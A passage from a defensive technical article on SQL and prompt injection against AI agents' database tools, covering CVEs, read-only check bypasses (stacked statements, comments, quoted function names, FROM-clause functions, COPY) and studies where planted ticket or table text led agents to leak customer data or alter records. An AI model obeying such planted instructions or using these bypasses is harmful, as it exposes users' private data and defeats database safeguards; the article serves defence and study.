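sent:     USE shop; SELECT 'hello'; SELECT status FROM orders
```

The validator checked only the first part of the SQL, so it didn't stop the extra statement. Akamai concluded that anyone with access to a connected client could run arbitrary commands on the Doris database. Akamai reported the flaw on 27 November 2025, and Apache issued a patch on 30 December. NVD's *CVE-2025-66335* (2026) lists 0.6.1 as the first unaffected version.

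A second flaw in the same server also involved a database name. In *CVE-2025-66336*, Kirs (2026) reports that the server joined the name to a query for metadata (information about the database's tables and columns) and ran the query without the caller's authorisation context. A caller could therefore read metadata from outside the permitted database. Version 0.6.1 fixes this flaw too.

Many databases keep metadata in ordinary tables, where a database name is a value in a column. A developer can bind the name in a query on those tables, although the same name after `USE` would need an allowlist. If the Doris metadata query read from such a table, binding would have stopped the injection, but the developers would still have had to pass on the caller's authorisation.

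### Injected SQL that stores instructions

An attacker can also use SQL injection to store text that an agent later follows. Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* gives the example of a support agent much like the shop's. The agent uses a server for SQLite, a small database that often runs inside another program. Anthropic published the server as a reference implementation and said it wasn't meant for production.

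In the example, customers submit tickets through a web form. The workflow screens "pending" tickets for prompt injection, and the agent handles tickets marked "open". If the ticket's text becomes part of the SQL, a customer can change the status:

```
fixed text:  INSERT INTO tickets (body, status) VALUES ('VALUE', 'pending')
value:       hello', 'open') --
query:       INSERT INTO tickets (body, status) VALUES ('hello', 'open') --', 'pending')
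```

Two hyphens start a comment in SQL, so the database ignores everything after them and stores "hello" as an open ticket that nobody has screened. Trend Micro's attacker achieves the same result by adding a second ticket containing instructions for the model. The agent later reads this ticket, follows the instructions and emails customer data to the attacker.

A bound parameter would have kept the ticket "pending", so the workflow would have screened it. The screening might still have missed the instructions, because binding prevents text from becoming SQL but doesn't change how a model reads it later.

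This is harder to fix than it looks because the line that Trend Micro marks as vulnerable receives a complete query from the caller. Trend Micro's quick patch lets the caller send values separately and rejects any query that contains a semicolon. If the model still writes the ticket's text straight into the query, there are no separate values to bind. The "hello" query above would also pass the semicolon check, since it contains none. A fixed-query tool for saving tickets would be more reliable because the model would supply only the text.

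Trend Micro reported the flaw on 11 June 2025. Anthropic, which had archived the code on 29 May, considered the report out of scope and planned no patch. By then other developers had copied the code more than 5,000 times. Trend Micro believes many copies are probably in production, though the number of copies doesn't show how many are in use.

### When the model writes the whole query

Binding can't help `run_sql`, because its argument is the entire query and there is no developer's code to keep it apart from. Even a perfectly formed query may be one that the shop didn't want. Consider this one:

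```
SELECT status FROM orders WHERE id = 4418
```

The query is fine if the customer who placed order 4418 asked about that order, but not if Ortiz did. The text is identical in both cases, so the shop can't tell them apart by checking the query's grammar. It has to decide which queries each user may run, and it needs to know who the user is to enforce that decision.

### The prompt-to-SQL study

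*From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2025) was the first study of attacks on whole-query tools and is now mostly of historical interest. It tested a chatbot for a job-listing website. The study came out in 2023, and a revised version appeared in 2025 at ICSE, a software engineering conference. The original chatbot used GPT-3.5 and version 0.0.189 of LangChain, a framework for connecting models to tools and data.

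LangChain sent the model the user's question and the database's structure. The model wrote a query, LangChain ran it, and the model used the results to write an answer. The researchers tested two designs, a "chain" that could run one query per question and an "agent" that could run several. Both connected to the database without restrictions, so the model was the only safeguard.

The researchers repeated each of seven attacks 30 times. The table shows the success rates.

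| Attack | Chain | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | 100% | 100% |
| Change another user's record | 100% | 100% |
| Read the whole table of users | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a table despite a rule in the prompt | 100% | 100% |
| Read another user's data despite a rule in the prompt | 100% | 100% |
| Plant text that falsifies an answer | 100% | 60% |
| Plant text that triggers several queries | Not possible | 100% |

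The first three attacks needed no trick. A user typed a command or asked in plain English, and the chatbot complied. The researchers then added rules to the developer's instructions, and the simplest attacks failed. When user 1 asked for user 2's email address, the model wrote a query with two conditions that no record could meet:

```
SELECT email FROM users WHERE user_id = 2 AND user_id = 1
```

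The database returned nothing. But when the attacker claimed to be user 2, the model dropped the second condition and the attack worked. To get past the rule against changing data, the attacker used a longer message that included a made-up record showing that the chatbot had already obeyed.

In the last attack, the attacker hid instructions in a job description. When another user asked about job listings, the agent changed a victim's email address, which could let the attacker take over the victim's account. It then answered the user's question without mentioning the malicious listing.

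The researchers also tried the four attacks on restricted prompts with seven models. They simplified the attack text for most of the other models, so the next table shows which attacks they got to work at least once, not how often.

| Model | Both direct attacks | Planted false answer | Planted text with several queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4 | Yes | Yes | No in 2023, yes in the revised study |
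| PaLM 2 | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Llama 2 70B | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Vicuna 33B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guanaco 65B | Yes, in a chain | Yes, in a chain | Not tested |
| Tulu 30B | Yes, in a chain | Not tested | Not tested |

GPT-4 was the hardest to manipulate. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 changed the victim's email address, but they either revealed the attack in the answer or kept repeating the change. Guanaco and Tulu made too many mistakes to work as agents, so the untested cases in their rows don't show that they are safe.

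Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025) also hired two security analysts to attack five open-source applications for their revised study, *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*. The analysts had up to three hours per application and succeeded with almost every attack that applied. Two applications were immune to some attacks because of their code. One blocked queries that change data, and the other ran only one query per question, so planted text couldn't trigger a second.

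### The study's four defences

The researchers in the original study tested four defences using an online bookshop with about two million reviews. Together the defences stopped all seven attacks, but none stopped all seven by itself.

| Defence | Attacks it stopped | Time added |
|---|---|---|
| Database permissions that allow only reading | The three direct attacks that change data, and the planted text with several queries | Negligible |
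| Rewriting the query | The two attacks that read other users' data | 1.87 ms |
| Loading the user's data in advance | The same two | 0.7 ms |
| A second model that inspects query results | The two attacks with planted text | About 0.4 s |

Rewriting deals most directly with the question of which queries a user may run. A program parses the model's query and replaces each sensitive table with a smaller one that contains only the current user's rows. For a customer with ID 52, it would make this change:

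```
model's query:  SELECT status FROM orders
rewritten:      SELECT status FROM (SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 52) AS mine
```

The outer query can be anything, but it can read only that customer's orders. The ID has to come from the customer's login, since a model might accept a false one. The program also has to find every reference to a sensitive table, and a poor parser could miss one in a complicated query.

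Loading data in advance means putting the user's own records in the prompt, so that the model doesn't need to query for them. This works for a customer with three orders, but a large amount of data uses too many tokens. It protects other users' records only if the model can't query for them.

In the revised study, the researchers replaced database permissions with a program that checks whether a query only reads data, because they wanted defences that fit inside LangChain. They also improved the second model, which they call a guard. At first, a GPT-3.5 guard given only the query results caught 55% of 60 planted texts. It caught 88% when it was also given the user's question, and all 60 when it had to write out its reasoning before deciding. The final version caught 99.55% of 1,120 planted texts and raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results.

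These figures probably overstate how well the guard would resist a determined attacker. The larger set consisted of the analysts' texts and model-generated variations of them, and nobody revised the texts to get past the guard. In AutoDojo, revised attacks beat other filters much more often than fixed ones did. Pedro and colleagues describe the guard as a best-effort defence.

### Newer tests

More recent models are still vulnerable. In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted SQL in table cells and column comments, then gave data-analysis agents ordinary tasks. They counted an attack as successful if it had any unauthorised effect. In DB-GPT, an open-source agent framework, the attacks succeeded 48% of the time with GPT-5.2, 44% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 24% with each of Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2.

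Each rate comes from 25 planted texts, so the difference between GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.6 is a single text. The rates aren't directly comparable with those from 2023, because the attacks were different and Wang and colleagues didn't tune theirs to the models. Newer models have since replaced some of those tested. Still, the results give the shop little reason to expect a better model alone to make `run_sql` safe.

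Wang and colleagues also tested two commercial services in May 2026. The same type of attack succeeded 24% of the time against Google's BigQuery agent and never against Databricks Genie Code. The Databricks agent often cited a policy when it refused, which suggests that strong standing instructions help, but the researchers couldn't see what else protected the service.

Another of their tests shows why checking queries one at a time may not be enough. Suppose an analyst may see total tax by region but not any individual's tax, and the North region has one taxpayer:

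```
total for all regions:         900
total for all except North:    850
the taxpayer in North paid:     50
```

Each query is permitted on its own, but together they reveal the private figure. Attacks that split a forbidden question into permitted ones succeeded against DB-GPT in 16% to 44% of cases, depending on the model. To stop them, a system has to track what it has already told each user. Permitted queries can also require too much computation. In one test, a query combined two tables of 13.8 million rows each and left the agent unresponsive for 30 minutes.

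Models also break access rules when nobody is attacking them. Fei and Yang (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, added user roles and permissions to three existing sets of database questions to make 21,502 test cases. They put each role's permissions in the prompt and asked the model either to write a permitted query or to refuse. Many systems that did well without restrictions did much worse once restrictions were added, especially those with open-weight models. Some models reasoned correctly about the rules and then wrote a forbidden query anyway. Training on examples or including examples in the prompt helped only a little.

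A model that understands a database's access rules is useful because it can find a permitted way to answer, or explain a refusal, instead of sending a query that the database will reject. Fei and Yang don't suggest that such a model should replace the database's own access controls.

### Replacing whole queries with fixed ones

Pedro and colleagues recommend that developers use parameterised queries, meaning queries with bound parameters, instead of letting a model write SQL. The shop could do this by replacing `run_sql` with a few fixed-query tools. The query for `order_status` would then be:

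```
SELECT status FROM orders WHERE id = ? AND customer_id = ?
```

The model supplies the order number, and the application supplies the customer ID from the account that opened the ticket. If hostile text leads the model to look up order 4418, the database returns nothing unless that order belongs to that customer. The model can't change the customer ID because the tool has no argument for it.

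Predefined queries make the agent less flexible. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025), a paper on controlling how data flows between databases and agents, points out that developers who use them have to predict all the data that future tasks will need. That's probably manageable for customer support, where most tickets concern orders, deliveries and refunds, and an employee can handle the rest.

An analyst who explores sales data has a better reason to want whole queries. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) suggests a design for this case in which the model writes the query and the code that analyses its results, but never reads the data that comes back. Text planted in the database then can't influence the model. The analyst can still ask for data that they shouldn't see, so the database has to limit what the query can access.

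## Why read-only checks on query text fail

The support agent uses `run_sql` only to look things up, so it doesn't need to change the database. Many SQL tools offer a read-only mode for this situation. The model may write any query, but the tool is supposed to run only those that change nothing.

Often the tool tries to keep that promise by examining the query's text before sending it. The simplest check looks at the first word. OSV's *GHSA-65hm-pwj5-73pw* (2025) describes one in a database server for MCP by ExecuteAutomation. Slightly shortened, the code was:

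```
if (!query.trim().toLowerCase().startsWith("select"))
    throw new Error("Only SELECT queries are allowed");
```

The read-only check in CVE-2025-59333 tested only whether a query started with SELECT, SQL's command for reading. It refused a query that started with DELETE, so it blocked a model that sent one by mistake. But it ignored everything after the first word, so a query could start with SELECT and still include a second statement or call a function that does more than read.

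### More than one statement

Many database libraries accept several SQL statements in one string, separated by semicolons, including the library that ExecuteAutomation's server used for PostgreSQL. A query could therefore begin with a harmless SELECT, pass the check, and continue with a statement that changed data. Node.js Security reports that a server from the database company Xata had a similar flaw, because its developers assumed that the library would run only one query at a time. Xata removed the server's code altogether.

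Anthropic's reference server for PostgreSQL used what looks like a much stronger method. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) works through it. The server didn't examine the query at all. It relied on transactions, which are groups of statements that a database keeps or discards together. If a program declares a transaction read-only, PostgreSQL refuses any statement in it that would change the stored data. The server sent each query like this:

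```
client.query("BEGIN TRANSACTION READ ONLY")
client.query(sql)
client.query("ROLLBACK")
```

ROLLBACK ends a transaction and discards its changes. Another command, COMMIT, ends a transaction and keeps them.

When the researchers sent a single statement to delete every table, PostgreSQL rejected it. A developer who ran the same test would probably have concluded that read-only mode worked.

However, the second line passes the model's text to a function that accepts several statements. The text could therefore end the transaction and carry on:

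```
server:        start a read-only transaction
model's text:  end the transaction
model's text:  any other statement, which may now write
server:        roll back
```

By the last step there is no transaction to roll back, so PostgreSQL only issues a warning. In Datadog's example, a chatbot user presents such a query as preparation for a migration and asks the agent to run it as written, and the query deletes all the tables in the database.

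Datadog calls this SQL injection. Su and Wassermann's definition supports the label, even for a tool whose purpose is to run whatever SQL it receives. If the developer permits one complete statement as input, no single node of the permitted kind in the parse tree covers text that contains two statements.

The repair changes the middle line:

```
client.query({ name: "sandboxed-statement", text: sql, values: [] })
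```

Giving the query a name makes the library use a prepared statement. PostgreSQL allows only one SQL command in each prepared statement, so it rejects the whole text if it contains more than one. Developers normally use prepared statements to bind parameters, but the patch passes no values and uses one only for this limit. The model can still send a command that ends the transaction, but nothing can follow it in the same call.

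The researchers also found a problem with shared connections. Opening a database connection takes time, so the server kept a pool of open connections and reused them. Some settings changed on a connection stay changed until it closes. In a demonstration, the researchers ended the transaction and then set a one-millisecond time limit on statements. After that, any slower query on the same connection failed, even if it came from another user. By default, the pool closed a connection only after it had been idle for ten seconds, so on a busy server the failures could continue for a long time.

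A database role without write permission wouldn't have prevented this, because any role can change its own session's time limit. The patch therefore closes the connection after every call, which makes each call a little slower.

The first release, on 19 November 2024, contained the flaw, and a researcher reported it eight days later. Datadog found it independently and reported it with a patch on 1 April 2025. Zed's developers, who maintain their own copy of the server, applied the patch the day they received it. Anthropic fixed its source code on 29 May and archived the project the same day. When Datadog published its account of the flaw in August, Anthropic still hadn't published a repaired package, and people were downloading the vulnerable one about 21,000 times a week.

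### A success message that hid a write

ProxySQL passes queries between applications and their databases. The check in its `run_sql_readonly` tool was longer than ExecuteAutomation's. It converted the query to capital letters, refused it if it contained any blocklisted string, and accepted it if it started with a permitted word such as SELECT. But for MySQL databases, the tool opened its connections with an option that allows several statements in one query. In *CVE-2026-48774*, Sawicki describes getting past the check with a SELECT followed by a statement that renamed a table, an operation the blocklist didn't cover.

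The tool returned only the result of the SELECT, so Sawicki had to look in the database to see that the table had a new name. A model, or an employee reading the agent's log of results, would have had no sign that anything had changed.

The next query failed with an error about commands being out of sync, because the tool had returned the connection to its pool without reading the second statement's result. That error was the one clue, so an owner who finds it in old logs has good reason to check what ran just before it.

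Sawicki argues that this was more than an SQL tool running SQL, because permission to use a read-only tool doesn't include permission to write. Each design choice was understandable on its own, but combining them created the flaw.

Published sources list different affected versions. Sawicki reproduced the flaw in the official releases 4.0.6 to 4.0.8 and says 4.0.9 fixes it. OSV's *CVE-2026-48774* lists versions 3.0.0 to 3.0.8 as affected, so users of the 3.0 series may also be at risk.

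A tool could refuse every query that contains a semicolon, but sometimes a semicolon is only data:

```
SELECT id FROM deliveries WHERE note = 'Fragile; keep dry'
```

This is one statement, and the shop would want it to run. To allow it, the tool has to identify where quoted text begins and ends exactly as the database does. Sawicki recommends parsing the query and checking every statement in it, and turning off the option for multiple statements. Turning off the option is simpler and probably more reliable, because the database then rejects the extra statement itself.

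Limiting the input to one statement doesn't guarantee that it only reads data. In PostgreSQL, a SELECT query can start with a WITH clause, which defines a preliminary step that can change data. DBHub, an open-source MCP server for several kinds of database, needed a repair to its read-only check for such queries, according to *Fix* (calghar, 2026), a later proposal to improve that check.

### Missing and disguised words

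Amazon's cloud division, AWS, publishes MCP servers for PostgreSQL and MySQL. In September 2026 it disclosed a flaw in the read-only mode of each.

The PostgreSQL server was read-only by default and enforced this with a blocklist, which AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) describes as incomplete. HOL's *CVE-2026-85787* compares the code before and after the repair to show what was missing. The list included SET, the command that changes a setting for the current database session. The check sensibly matched SET only as a whole word, because otherwise it would refuse any query that mentions a column called `settlement_date`. But PostgreSQL's `set_config` function changes the same settings, and the check let it through because this kind of pattern matching counts an underscore as part of a word. A supposedly read-only query could then change security settings for the session.

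The fix blocked `set_config` in read-only mode. It also blocked functions that make the database connect to other servers. An attacker could have used these functions to reach internal addresses. Rapid7 describes a related flaw in the same versions, CVE-2026-87911, that could let a query run operating-system commands on the database's host.

An attacker needed no login for any of this. AWS describes an attacker who puts SQL into content that a legitimate user later submits through the server, much as Ortiz's text reaches `run_sql` when an employee asks the agent to handle a ticket. AWS released the fixed version, 1.1.7, on 25 June 2026 but did not publish the CVE until 4 September. Owners who wait for a CVE before upgrading would have run the flawed version for ten weeks after the fix was available.

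The MySQL server's blocklist contained the right words, but an attacker could disguise them with comments. SQL allows a comment in the middle of a statement, and MySQL treats it like a space:

```
SELECT/* any text */'hello'
```

A pattern that expects only spaces between two forbidden words won't match if there is a comment between them, even though MySQL still accepts the query. Lutra Security's *Incomplete list of disallowed inputs in awslabs mysql-mcp-server* (2026) reports that this flaw, CVE-2026-85788, could let a query read and write files through the database. It affected versions of the server up to 1.0.21 and is fixed in 1.0.23.

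Deleting comments before checking a query can miss SQL that MySQL will run, because MySQL executes the contents of one special kind of comment. If a tool deletes those comments too, it checks a shorter query than the one MySQL runs. DBHub also had this flaw and needed another repair. In MySQL, two hyphens start an ordinary comment only if a space or similar character follows them, so a checker that treats every pair of hyphens as the start of a comment could skip text that MySQL treats as code.

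afiqsazlan, in *laravel-mcp-safe-sql*, a read-only tool for MySQL, copies MySQL's comment rules exactly "because every divergence is a bypass." The tool refuses the special comments outright.

Names can also have more than one spelling. In PostgreSQL, double quotation marks around a lower-case name usually make no difference, so these two calls to a function that capitalises text both return "HELLO":

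```
SELECT upper('hello')
SELECT "upper"('hello')
```

Langroid, a framework for building agents, still had trouble with read-only checks after two repairs. Its SQLChatAgent lets a model write database queries. Miggo's *Security Vulnerability Report* describes the first flaw, which let an outsider who influenced the query run programs on the database's host if the agent's database role had enough privileges. Version 0.63.0 added a parser that permitted only SELECT statements and a blocklist of dangerous patterns. OSV's *GHSA-pmch-g965-grmr* (2026) records that the blocklist omitted a family of PostgreSQL functions that read or list files on the server. The developers then added a pattern for those functions.

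The new pattern matched the function's name only if an opening bracket came next, with nothing but optional spaces between them. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2577* (2026) lists three ways around it, registered as CVE-2026-54760. PostgreSQL still ran the function when a query put the name in quotation marks, put a comment before the bracket, or combined quotation marks with the name of the function's schema (the named group of database objects it belongs to).

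Langroid was already parsing the query, and the parser, which handled quotation marks and comments, could have supplied the function's plain name. But the developers used the parser only to confirm that the statement was a SELECT, and ran the blocklist on the original text. Miggo reports that the latest fix adds a check on the parsed query. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54760* (2026) gives 0.65.1 as the first safe version.

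Cleaning up a query before checking it can also create an opening. In May 2026 calghar proposed adding a blocklist of dangerous functions to DBHub for each type of database it supports. An automated reviewer pointed out that DBHub deletes everything in double quotation marks before it checks a query, so the blocklist would miss a quoted function name that the database still receives. The reviewer also found several functions missing from the list. calghar added those but did not fix the quotation mark problem, because that would have meant changing how DBHub prepares every query for checking.

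### Functions inside a SELECT

A SELECT can call functions that do more than calculate a value. An application's own stored functions may update records, and PostgreSQL has built-in functions that disconnect other users or read files on the database server. OSV describes a valid query for ExecuteAutomation's server that began with SELECT and contained no second statement, yet stopped another user's long-running query.

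A read-only transaction doesn't stop all of these functions. PostgreSQL prevents a stored function from updating a table during such a transaction, but it still allows functions that disconnect a user or read a file, because neither action changes a table. calghar notes that PostgreSQL controls access to these functions through the role's privileges, whether or not the transaction is read-only.

Postgres MCP Pro restricted queries much more carefully than the other tools did. Its restricted mode parsed each query and checked the result against two allowlists, one of permitted syntax and one of permitted functions. It also ran the query in a read-only transaction. It still had a gap, CVE-2026-85620, which can be seen in the syntax tree that the parser produces.

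Each node in the tree has a type that depends on its role in the query. Suppose a database has a harmless function called `greet()` that returns "hello", and `greet` isn't on the list of permitted functions. PostgreSQL lets a query call it in two places. It can be among the values to return, or it can come after FROM, where a query usually names a table. In simplified form, the trees are:

```
SELECT greet()

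  SELECT statement
    values to return
      FuncCall: greet            name checked

SELECT * FROM greet()

  SELECT statement
    values to return
      all columns
    where the rows come from
      RangeFunction: greet       name not checked
```

The validator checked the type of each node in the tree. For a `FuncCall`, it also checked the function's name against the allowlist, so it refused the first query. The second query uses `RangeFunction`, the node type for a function used in place of a table. The validator permitted that type without checking the function's name, so the query ran.

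There was good reason to permit `RangeFunction`, since analysts often use functions in place of tables, for example to generate a list of dates. But the check also accepted functions that read files in the same position. VulnCheck's *Postgres MCP Pro 0.3.0 Restricted-Mode Bypass via FROM-Clause Function* credits George Chen with discovering the bypass and rates its severity 9.2 out of 10. The actual harm depends on the database role that runs the query. A PostgreSQL superuser can always read server files, while an ordinary role can do so only if an administrator has granted it that right.

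Chen reported the flaw on 6 June 2026, according to Forkast. OSV's *CVE-2026-85620* (2026) appeared on 4 September. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-85620* listed no fixed version in early December.

Microsoft's validator for Semantic Kernel had a similar weakness because it parsed the code but checked only some types of node. A parser solves the problem of disguised names, but the developer still has to decide how to handle every type of node that could call a function. It would be safer to reject any type that has no check, so that an oversight blocks a legitimate query instead of allowing a dangerous one.

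Even complete coverage of the tree has a limit, because part of a query's effect may depend on code stored in the database. A database can contain views, which are saved queries that look like tables. If the shop has a view called `recent_orders` that calls a function, this query calls it too:

```
SELECT * FROM recent_orders
```

The tree for this query contains only the view's name. To find the function, the checker would have to look up the view's definition in the database, and then the definitions of any views or functions it uses.

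### Why the mismatch keeps recurring

A text check and a database are separate programs that interpret the same string. If they interpret a query differently, an attacker may be able to exploit the difference. The database's developers don't know which tools have lists of its keywords and functions, so they have no reason to keep the database consistent with those lists. A new version of PostgreSQL can add a function with side effects, which makes every previously complete blocklist incomplete.

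Tools that support several databases have to repeat this work for each one, because a comment in one database can be code in another, and each has its own dangerous functions. calghar's proposal needed separate lists for PostgreSQL, MySQL and SQL Server, and the reviewer found omissions in two of them.

Repairs also tend to be narrow. A researcher reports a particular query, and the developers block it. This is quick and easy to test, but it leaves the method of checking query text unchanged. Langroid's developers blocked the missing functions by name, and within days of the advisory for that flaw, a second advisory covered disguised versions of the same names. DBHub went through a similar sequence involving WITH clauses, special comments and functions.

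The problem seems to be widespread. Vivek (2026) reports in *MCP Servers for SQL* that in July 2026 the penetration tester Maximilian Hildebrand found ways around read-only mode in 14 SQL servers, including the official one for the MariaDB database. The causes were incomplete blocklists, poor validation of multiple statements and WITH clauses, and tool arguments inserted directly into SQL. Vivek, who founded a company that sells database software, gives a second-hand account and misdates Datadog's study, so the details need some caution. However, the causes match the flaws in the individual advisories.

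### What a text check is good for

Most bad queries probably come from ordinary mistakes. A model that misunderstands a request might write a DELETE when the user only wanted to hide some rows from a report. Even a simple check of the query's first word stops that DELETE, and it can return a clear message, such as "This tool can only read data", which helps the model correct itself. The database would also refuse the query if the role couldn't write, but the tool can explain why in terms that suit the task.

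A check can also prevent accidents while a database role has more rights than it should. It is quick to add, while changing the role may take weeks if other programs share it. calghar acknowledged that DBHub's documentation says read-only mode isn't a security boundary, but argued that a tool that already refuses DELETE should also refuse functions that can do similar damage. Adding those functions to the list of refused operations is reasonable as long as nobody treats the longer list as a reason to keep a powerful role.

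Refused queries are also useful evidence. An agent that normally reads orders has little reason to send two statements at once or call a function that reads files. If it does, the shop should look at the ticket the agent was handling.

Despite these benefits, a check on text also refuses legitimate queries. If a blocklist forbids the word "drop", the agent can't search delivery notes for "drop off at reception". The first version of calghar's list refused any MySQL query that used `load_file` as a column name. Developers can reduce such errors by parsing the query, but a parser may not support every feature of the database, and the tool has to refuse any query it can't parse.

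The name "read-only mode" may do some harm because it suggests a guarantee. AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) calls the mode only "a best-effort safeguard" and says the effective limit is the database user's permissions. Brookhaven National Laboratory (BNL) in the US runs Postgres MCP Pro in restricted mode, but also gives the server a database role that can only run SELECT and has a time limit of 15 seconds per statement. With that role, a write that gets past the text check still fails at the database.

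## What an injected query can do: database privileges

In its September 2026 bulletin on the MySQL server, AWS said that "the effective boundary is the permissions of the configured MySQL user." The same is true of other SQL tools. A database checks permissions after it has parsed a query and identified the tables and functions it uses, so a comment or an odd spelling that gets past a text check does not affect the permission check.

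### Roles and grants

In PostgreSQL, a new role can't normally read tables that belong to other roles. A table's owner or an administrator adds rights with the GRANT command:

```
CREATE ROLE support_agent LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON orders TO support_agent;
```

This role can read orders, but if it tries to delete one, PostgreSQL returns a permission error. GRANT also works on single columns, so a role could read customers' names without their email addresses. Administrators can grant one role to another, which gives the second role all the rights of the first, so a role's direct grants may not show everything it can do.

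A superuser skips nearly all of these checks. A table's owner can read, change and delete the table without any grant. Applications often log in as the owner so that they can alter their own tables during upgrades. A developer who adds an agent may reuse that login because it already works.

Suppose text in Ortiz's ticket leads the model to send this query through `run_sql`:

```
SELECT name, email FROM customers
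```

The table shows the result under four roles, assuming they have no other rights. The last two columns show what a different query could do.

| Role behind `run_sql` | Result of this query | What another query could change | Files and programs on the database server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superuser | Every customer's name and email | Everything in the database | Whatever the server's own account can use |
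| Owner of the shop's tables | The same list | Those tables, including deleting them | None |
| Reader of all tables | The same list | None of the shop's data | None |
| Reader of two views, on orders and deliveries | Permission error | None of the shop's data | None |

Removing write permission protects the shop's data from damage, but an injected query can return the full customer list under any of the first three roles, and that list could then end up in a reply.

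### Rights that lead to files and programs

A database server runs as a process under its own operating system account, and some SQL commands make it open files or start programs.

PostgreSQL's `COPY` command moves data between a table and a file or program. According to the *COPY* page of the official manual, the server opens the file or starts the program on its own machine, under its own account. A sandbox around `run_sql` wouldn't contain that program, because the tool only sends the query. The server also starts the program through a shell, so a developer who builds the program's command line from untrusted text risks command injection inside an SQL query.

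To use COPY this way, a role must be a superuser or a member of `pg_read_server_files`, `pg_write_server_files` or `pg_execute_server_program`. Version 11 added these three roles, which let an administrator give a program this access without making it a superuser (Paquier, 2018, *Postgres 11 highlight*). But PostgreSQL's *Predefined Roles* warns that all three "could be used to gain superuser-level access", because direct file access bypasses the database's permission checks. For example, a role that can read the server's files can read the ones that store tables it has no right to query.

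According to MySQL's manual, an account with the FILE privilege can read any file on the host that the database server can read, including the files of every database. It can also create files wherever the server can write, but can't overwrite existing ones. An administrator can restrict reading and writing to one folder with the `secure_file_priv` setting. AWS advises owners of its MySQL server to withhold FILE unless they need it. The flaw that let queries hide behind comments could lead to file access only if the account had this privilege.

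SQL Server has a procedure called `xp_cmdshell`, which passes a string to the Windows command shell and returns the output as rows of text. Microsoft disables it by default because attackers have used it to gain further rights. Once an administrator enables it, callers need the CONTROL SERVER permission, and their commands run with the rights of the SQL Server service account, which are often greater than the command needs. An administrator can let other users call the procedure through a proxy account with fewer rights. Disabling the procedure offers little protection if the agent logs in as an administrator, because an administrator can enable it with a query.

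An ordinary support agent needs none of these rights. Before connecting `run_sql`, the shop could check whether the agent's database role has any of them, including through membership in another role.

### A failed check and a powerful role

The default read-only mode in AWS's PostgreSQL server was supposed to check the text of a query and refuse any that could start a program, but a crafted COPY command could get past it (CVE-2026-87911). If the query ran under a powerful enough role, the database would then run an operating-system command on its own host.

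In its bulletin of 9 September 2026, AWS limits the flaw to deployments that met all of these conditions:

- The MCP server was older than version 1.1.7.
- It connected to a PostgreSQL server that the owner managed.
- The configured role was a superuser or belonged to `pg_execute_server_program`.

Managed database services generally don't let customers run programs on the host, which probably explains the second condition. On a self-managed server, the account that PostgreSQL creates during installation is a superuser, and a developer in a hurry may use it for everything.

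With an ordinary role, the same command would still have passed the faulty check, but PostgreSQL would have refused to run it. AWS has fixed the check but still says the strongest control is a dedicated role with only the necessary privileges. It tells owners not to connect as a superuser, as `rds_superuser` (the administrator role on its managed service) or as the database cluster's master user. For read-only work, AWS recommends granting the role only the rights to connect, use the necessary schemas and read from them. It also recommends making the role's transactions read-only by default.

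### Why a read-only transaction isn't enough

That last setting helps prevent accidents, but it doesn't remove the right to run programs. PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION* lists the commands that a read-only transaction blocks. They include commands that insert, update or delete rows in ordinary tables, commands that create or delete tables, and COPY when it loads data into an ordinary table.

COPY TO sends a table's contents to a file or program. Because it only reads from the table, PostgreSQL allows it in a read-only transaction if the role has the necessary rights. The program that receives the data can do anything the server's account can do. According to PostgreSQL's manual, a read-only transaction doesn't prevent all writes to disk.

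A role can also override its read-only default for a single transaction, but it can't give itself a privilege it lacks. The shop should therefore rely on the grants and treat the default as an extra safeguard.

### Functions that lend their owner's rights

A stored function can give back access that an administrator has carefully withheld. PostgreSQL normally runs a function with the caller's rights, but a developer can mark it SECURITY DEFINER, which makes it run with its owner's rights. Suppose another of the shop's applications uses this function, which belongs to the owner of the customer table:

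```
CREATE FUNCTION email_of(wanted int) RETURNS text
  LANGUAGE sql SECURITY DEFINER
  AS 'SELECT email FROM customers WHERE id = wanted';
```

By default, every role may execute a new function. The role that can read only two views would get a permission error if it queried the customer table, but it could call `email_of(53)` and receive customer 53's email address. A query that called the function for every possible customer number would return every customer's address. Like Hardy's compiler, the function runs with privileges that its caller doesn't have.

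These functions can also be useful for restricting access. PostgreSQL's *CREATE FUNCTION* gives the example of a function that checks a password without letting the caller read the password table. But if the function refers to the table by its short name, PostgreSQL looks for it among temporary tables first. A caller who can create a temporary table with the same name can fill it with a password of their choice, and the function will check against that table instead. CYBERTEC's *Abusing SECURITY DEFINER functions in PostgreSQL* (2019) describes an attack through such functions.

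PostgreSQL recommends setting the function's search order so that temporary tables come last. The developer should also revoke the default right to execute the function and grant it only to roles that need it. Doing this in the same transaction that creates the function leaves no moment when everyone can call it.

Triggers, which run code when data changes, can also make one user unintentionally execute another user's code. PostgreSQL's *Function Security* says the strongest protection is tight control over who can define such objects. An agent that only answers questions does not need to define any.

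### The Supabase demonstration

In 2025 the security company General Analysis demonstrated how an agent's reading rights could expose private data. It used Supabase, a service that hosts PostgreSQL databases, and an invented support system much like the shop's. Pomerium, a company that sells access-control software, lists the rights of those involved:

| Who | Role | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | `anon` | Creates their own ticket and messages |
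| Support employee | `support` | Reads and answers tickets, but can't open sensitive tables |
| Developer's agent | `service_role` | Runs any SQL on any table |

The customer's ticket contained instructions addressed to the agent. When a developer asked Cursor to list the latest tickets, the agent read the instructions, copied the contents of the private `integration_tokens` table and added them to the ticket as a new message. The customer could then read the tokens on the support page. A support employee who followed the same instructions couldn't have opened that table.

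Willison calls this a "lethal trifecta" in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. A single MCP server gave the agent all three elements: access to private data, text from an outsider and a way to send data back.

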